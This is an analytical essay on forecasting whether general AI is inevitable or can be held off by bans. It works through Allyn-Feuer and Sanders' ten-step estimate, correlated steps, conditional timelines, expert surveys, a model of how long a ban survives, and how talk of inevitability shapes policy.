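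Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements and that people had to be careful with it, but he doesn't seem to expect harm that would make him prefer a joint halt. As long as he doesn't, the United States will keep building AI regardless of what China does.

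The talks could still change what both governments believe. If American and Chinese experts tested models in the same way, they would be more likely to agree on how dangerous the models are. The two governments would also have more reason to trust each other if both used the incident channel honestly. But none of the measures Bessent and Xinhua describe limits which models either country may train, so neither government has yet had to give up anything that would help it win the race.

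## How claims of inevitability and suppression are tested

No experiment can test whether general AI is inevitable, because nobody can observe the same thirty years both with and without a treaty. People instead judge the claim in advance by multiplying the chances of separate steps, asking forecasters for dates, and calculating how long a ban might hold. The results depend heavily on assumptions that are easy to miss, and publishing a forecast may change what people do.

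People can also test a claim that has a date by waiting, but being wrong counts much more against a nearly certain forecaster than being right counts in their favor. Suppose one person is 99% sure that general AI will exist by 2035 and another is 60% sure. If it does exist by then, the first person assigned that outcome 1.65 times the probability the second did (0.99/0.60), which is weak evidence of better judgment. If it doesn't, the second person assigned that outcome 40 times the probability the first did (0.40/0.01). The same applies to anyone who is certain that governments will suppress AI. A legislator who has to vote this year can't wait for either result, so the reasoning behind the forecasts matters too.

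### Multiplying ten steps

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They defined it as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, for no more than a person would cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* divides the route to such AI into ten steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have succeeded.

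| Step, to be achieved by 2043 | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies massively increase production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
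| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Seven of the ten steps are more likely than not, yet the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.4%. The method is attractive because people thinking about a distant goal tend to picture reaching it and forget how many things have to go right.

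Suppression accounts for little of the result. The 70% for regulation implies a 30% chance that governments would derail AI after the first five steps had succeeded. If governments could never do this, the 70% would become 100%, but the total would rise only to 0.57%. Assuming instead that cheap robots are certain, despite the physical obstacles to building them, would raise it to 0.67%. The cost estimate has the largest effect. Raising it from 16% to 50% brings the total to 1.2%, and raising it to 100% brings the total to 2.5%.

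Raising any one of the ten probabilities would not make this AI likely, but small changes to all ten have a large effect. If each step were half as likely to fail, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the combined probability would be 12%, thirty times the original. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every step will therefore be much too pessimistic about the combined probability.

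The result depends as much on the definition as on the estimates. Without the price limit, the robots and the expansion of chip and power production, the other seven estimates multiply to about 9%. That is closer to the chance of general AI in the usual sense, which doesn't require AI to be cheap or to have a body.

### When steps succeed together

Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the wrong chance of both happening if the events are connected. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a computer program that has to complete two steps, both of which succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step instead succeeded on heads and the other on tails, they could never both succeed.

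For two steps with chances p₁ and p₂, the general rule is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ, the correlation, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for unconnected steps, 1 when both steps succeed on heads, and −1 when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. With two 50% steps and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 37.5%. The effect grows with the number of steps. Ten unconnected 50% steps all succeed 0.1% of the time, but ten that depend on one coin all succeed 50% of the time.

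Readers raised this objection as soon as the forecast appeared. In an exchange under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the two forecasters agreed that the factors were "massively correlated" but replied that the estimates already allowed for it. For example, the 46% for chips and power is the chance given that AI can already do human work cheaply. Without that condition, their estimate would have been far lower. The reply is right about the arithmetic, because multiplying conditional chances gives the correct answer however closely the steps are connected.

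It doesn't show that anyone can estimate such chances well. To judge the step about chips, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI can learn almost any job and do it for less than $25 an hour. Investors would pay enormous sums for chips, and AI could help design the factories, so a forecaster who really imagined this world might choose a number well above 46%. Carlsmith, who used the same method to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people may find it hard to adjust their estimates fully for the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. He cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this kind of error the Multiple Stage Fallacy.

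The 40% for learning speed depends on disputed assumptions about how AI can practise. A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that developers can run ten thousand copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn. An AI that needed 10,000 one-hour rounds of practice, one after another, would finish in just over a year. One of the forecasters answered that this works for the board game Go, because a computer can simulate the board and tell who has won, but that self-driving cars need real roads and people to judge their mistakes, and an AI could hardly learn to teach swimming by practising on thousands of children. The forecaster also described a way round the problem, in which AI first becomes excellent at AI research and then uses that skill to learn everything else. If this happened, success at one step would make most of the later ones much more likely.

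The critic also objected that the forecast requires every step to succeed, even though a good result in one place could make up for a poor result in another. Suppose that five unrelated quantities, each as likely to be above average as below, are added together. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips. The forecasters replied that their conditional estimates dealt with this too, and the critic later accepted that one part of the criticism was unfair, since the paper discusses AI much more efficient than the brain. Still, estimating how likely a step is doesn't show that the step is necessary. Carlsmith calls the estimates built on his own premises lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without all of the premises being true.

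Another objection, from an exchange with Sanders, concerns timing. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success will probably come shortly before then, leaving little time for a war or a new law to derail progress. The objection is right, but ignoring derailment completely raises the total probability only to 1.1%.

Vernor Vinge made the opposite assumption in 1983, that people could be surer the singularity would come than of how it would come. According to Fisher and Severini, he called the details of the process "not important". That is reasonable if there are many independent routes, because one may succeed where others fail, but it is a poor argument if all the routes need the same thing, such as advanced chips. Vinge and people who multiply the probabilities of successive steps disagree largely about whether general AI has several possible routes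 or one long one.

### What has happened since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their forecast in early 2023, when GPT-4 was new. It runs to 2043, but events have already tested parts of it.

The 16% estimate of the chance that running costs will fall far enough looks too low. The estimate assumes that software and hardware together must become at least 100,000 times as efficient. Over twenty years, that requires efficiency to improve by a factor of about 1.8 a year (1.78²⁰ ≈ 100,000). The study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that algorithms alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of two to six a year. Training a model is different from running it, and the trend may not last until 2043, but if running costs fell at anything like that rate, the chance of success would be a good deal higher.

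The estimate for algorithms should probably also rise, because AI agents now do a good deal of AI research under human direction. But they are still weak at work that needs judgment, so nobody has completed this step yet. The evidence on cheap robots is mixed. Factories now make humanoids by the tens of thousands, but the best control programs still fail too often in unfamiliar surroundings.

Three years without decisive regulation provide very little evidence about whether regulation will derail AI. If the 30% chance that it does were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about 1.8% a year, and after three years without derailment, the chance for the remaining seventeen would still be 26%. The forecast also gave a 10% chance to delays caused by AI itself. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are small examples of such delays, but they lasted days or weeks, and the forecast is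 about delays long enough to prevent success by 2043.

Even if the last three years proved that the first three steps will succeed, the other seven estimates, which already assume that success, multiply to about 10%. So anyone who thinks cheap AI with robots is likely by 2043 must also disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about robots, factories, war or regulation.

An older forecast has gone wrong in the other direction, by putting general AI too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when general AI would arrive by comparing the computation it might need with biological quantities, such as the work a brain does. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated her method to allow for AI that speeds up its own improvement, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her guesses about how much computation general AI would need fit the progress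 since 2020 well, yet even 2043 now feels late. The mistake must therefore be elsewhere in the calculation, and in 2025 John Crox looked for it by comparing Davidson's figures with data from 2020 to 2025. Anyone can check a forecast this way long before its date if the forecaster has published the estimates that went into it.

### Dates that assume nobody intervenes

Many forecasts of general AI give a date for a world in which nobody deliberately slows it down. To turn such a date into a prediction, we also need the chance that somebody does. Let s be that chance, F the probability of general AI by a given year if nobody slows it down, and D the probability if somebody does. The overall probability is

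(1 − s)F + sD.

Suppose general AI has an 80% chance of arriving by a given year if there is no slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is one. Someone who thinks a slowdown is 10% likely would put the overall chance of arrival by that year at 73%. Someone who thinks a slowdown is 70% likely would put it at 31%. These two people agree about the technology and disagree only about how likely a slowdown is. Quoting the 80% can't settle their argument, because a forecast that assumes no slowdown is not evidence that none will occur.

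A conditional forecast also cannot be tested if its condition fails. If governments signed a treaty in 2028 and general AI hadn't arrived by 2035, nobody could show that it would have arrived without the treaty.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises a 2025 model of AI that improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, because the model explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" other than limited resources. The paper argues that people would notice such a change coming and respond. This is a good objection to the model as a prediction, though the model could still usefully describe what would happen if people didn't respond.

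The assumption is less obvious in the work of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group's original model predicts when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then estimates how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) AI would need to reach that point. The resulting date depends on how fast effective compute grows. A treaty that capped training would slow that growth, so calculating the date from recent growth assumes there will be no such treaty.

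Individual forecasters adjust the model's dates by judgment, and they could include the chance of a slowdown when they do. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), one of them lists past medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The median moved to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 that November. The reasons given for those changes concern corrections to the model, its new results and how much AI was helping programmers. A change in the chance of a ban is not among them. By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again.

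In the same post, the group says that general AI and superintelligence "will eventually be built", although it is highly uncertain when. The model estimates how soon AI could reach certain abilities if present trends continue. It doesn't test whether a ban could last for a century, so it doesn't support the claim that these systems will eventually be built.

Surveys of experts have a different problem, because they can combine all the reasons for delay in one number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Under the survey's demanding standard, AI must outperform a very good professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would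 agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

People who quote only "2050" leave out the condition that general AI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. The figure is approximate because the medians of two questions don't combine exactly. The 2050 date also excludes futures in which people prevent general AI until 2100. Those belong to the remaining 20%, along with futures in which general AI proves too difficult, so the 20% is not a forecast of suppression. The institute also asked which factors would enable or block general AI, and answers to that question could help separate the two.

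A survey's answer choices can also hide expectations of suppression. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) examines an earlier survey that asked panelists how many of them would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. It interprets the slow scenario as one in which AI would already be general or close to it. Someone who expected a ban in 2028 could have expressed that view only under "slow", together with people who expected impressive progress.

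Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did better in this respect because they estimated the effect of regulation separately, so readers can disagree with their 30% without guessing what it covers. If every forecaster stated s, F and D separately, readers could much more easily tell whether two forecasters disagreed about machines or about governments.

### How long a ban could last

People who expect lasting suppression need to show that a ban would survive, as well as that governments would adopt one. A simple model shows how demanding this is. Suppose n governments or companies could each build general AI, and each has a chance h of breaking the ban in any year. The ban survives T years only if none of them breaks it, so the chance of survival is

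S = (1 − h)ⁿᵀ.

If two actors each have an independent 2% chance of breaking the ban each year, its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. With ten actors, the chance is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The ban is more likely than not to fail within 18 years in the first case and within four years in the second. For the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years with two actors, each actor's yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%.

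The 2% is invented, and a better figure can't be estimated from history because nobody has a complete list of comparable bans. The model also assumes that the actors' decisions are independent and that the risk never changes. These thirty-year results show that both assumptions matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Two actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors, 2% risk each | 30% | 0.2% |
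| Half of the risk comes from events that affect everyone | 40% | 4% |
| All of the risk comes from events that affect everyone | 55% | 55% |
| Enforcement prevents three-quarters of violations | 74% | 22% |
| The yearly risk is unknown, and equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5% | 43% | 11% |
| The number of capable actors doubles every ten years | 6% | almost 0% |

Treating the risk from each government as independent may make a ban look more fragile than it is. If the main danger is a world war that would end the agreement for everyone at once, adding more members hardly increases the risk. Governments also watch one another, so each may be less likely to cheat if it sees the others complying, and more likely to if it suspects one of them of cheating.

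In the row with the unknown risk, the average risk is still 2%, but a ban among ten actors is about fifty times as likely to last as when the risk is known to be 2%. This is because nearly all the bans that last are ones whose risk was low from the start. People who don't know the yearly risk should be less sure that a ban will fail than someone who is certain it is 2%. They should also become more confident that it will last with each year it holds. If ten actors kept the ban for ten years, the chance that the risk was the lower figure would rise from 50% to about 96%.

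Falling costs have the opposite effect, because a project that only two countries can afford today may be open to many companies later, as Bostrom's conjecture about technological completion suggests. In the last row, the number of capable actors grows from two to four to eight, and the chance of survival falls from 30% to 6%. Enforcement could make up for this, but it would have to keep improving. Each time the number of actors doubled, inspectors would have to halve the risk from each one to hold the total risk steady.

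A ban on general AI will eventually fail if its yearly risk of failing stays constant, however small that risk is. This is the main mathematical argument that general AI is inevitable. But a ban could last forever if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose the combined risk from all actors starts at 4% a year and halves every decade, as governments learn to verify the ban and get used to living without general AI. The ban would then have about a 55% chance of lasting forever. Nobody knows whether the risk would fall like this, but permanent suppression is logically possible.

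The model may also be too pessimistic, because it measures how long everyone obeys the ban, and general AI could be held off for longer than that. Somebody who breaks the ban still has to build general AI, which could take years with a small number of hidden chips. Other countries might discover the project and stop it, or restore the agreement afterwards.

Even a long period of compliance would be limited evidence that a ban will last. Suppose a ban between two countries lasted thirty years without a violation. If each country had a 5% yearly risk of breaking it, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. Thirty years of compliance could therefore rule out yearly risks well above 5% per country, but not risks of 2% or 3%, which would probably end the ban within the next few decades.

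### Whether belief makes it true

If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the effects of AI will likewise depend on both what it can do and how people interpret it. Someone who expects general AI may invest in it, take a job building it or decide that opposing it is pointless.

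The game between the United States and China in the previous section shows that such a belief is decisive only when people are already close to changing their minds. If both governments feared AI as much as in the second table, each would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival holding back was above two-thirds. If talk of inevitability lowered the American estimate from 70% to 60%, the United States would start to build, even though the technology had not changed. If neither government feared AI, both would build regardless of such talk.

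Researchers have good evidence that prominent people talk about AI as if it were inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings, where industry witnesses said AI was unavoidable. For the study, Rachel Leach sorted the testimony by theme and recorded who had been invited. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so the hearings show what that industry tells legislators but are a poor guide to what experts or the public think.

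*The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman's is about 1,000 words long and confident, while Amodei's is about 10,000 words long and full of qualifications. The study finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but makes prophecies, presents general AI as the next stage of history, admits some risks within a hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem essential without mentioning that they sell something. The study argues that two rivals with reasons to sound different would not converge like this by choice alone, so the similarity probably comes from the position their companies share. That is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and the study accepts that imitation or common market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

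*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes research by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, then used this to argue for political leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that such stories can lock a country into the course they describe, because investments have to produce returns and politicians have to keep their promises.

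Oldenburg and Papyshev compare a text by MIRI, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that concentrates on AI's current harms. They write that all three movements behind these texts present the future of AI as already determined. This goes too far, because a group can think that disaster will follow if nobody acts and still think that people can act. MIRI's text calls for governments to stop or strictly regulate AI development, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves read DAIR as holding that people can reshape AI or reject it.

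The evidence that this talk changes decisions is much weaker. Fisher and Severini think belief in inevitability speeds up the race, and they find a related idea in a 1993 paper by Vinge, who claimed that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence first. But they analyse arguments and don't compare the decisions of companies that held the belief with those of companies that didn't. *The Compulsory Imaginary* says that its method can't show whether readers were persuaded. Senator Blumenthal agreed with the industry witnesses that AI was inevitable, but he may have believed it already.

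The lock-in that Bareis and Katzenbach describe has the same difficulty. A government that calls AI inevitable and then spends billions on it may have been persuaded by its own claim, or it may have wanted to spend the money for other reasons, such as jobs or defence, and used the claim to justify it. Both explanations predict the same documents and budgets.

An experiment could test whether hearing an argument that general AI is inevitable causes people to be less supportive of a pause. Researchers could give half of a large group such an argument, give the other half an article on something else, and then ask everyone whether they support a pause. If each half had 1,000 people, and support was 40% without the argument and 30% with it, the difference would be nearly five times its standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment still wouldn't show how a senator or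 a chief executive would react, since they hear such arguments constantly and have more at stake. For them, private records from the time of a decision would be better evidence than public speeches.

Expecting general AI soon could also make it less likely, because people may organise to stop it, as the dockworkers did with automated cranes. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before the AI exists. Company leaders also don't always act as if AI were inevitable. Amodei wrote one of the two essays that *The Compulsory Imaginary* analyses, yet two years later he asked for a law to slow AI down and delayed his own company's next model. He may still think general AI is certain to come, but he has tried to delay it.
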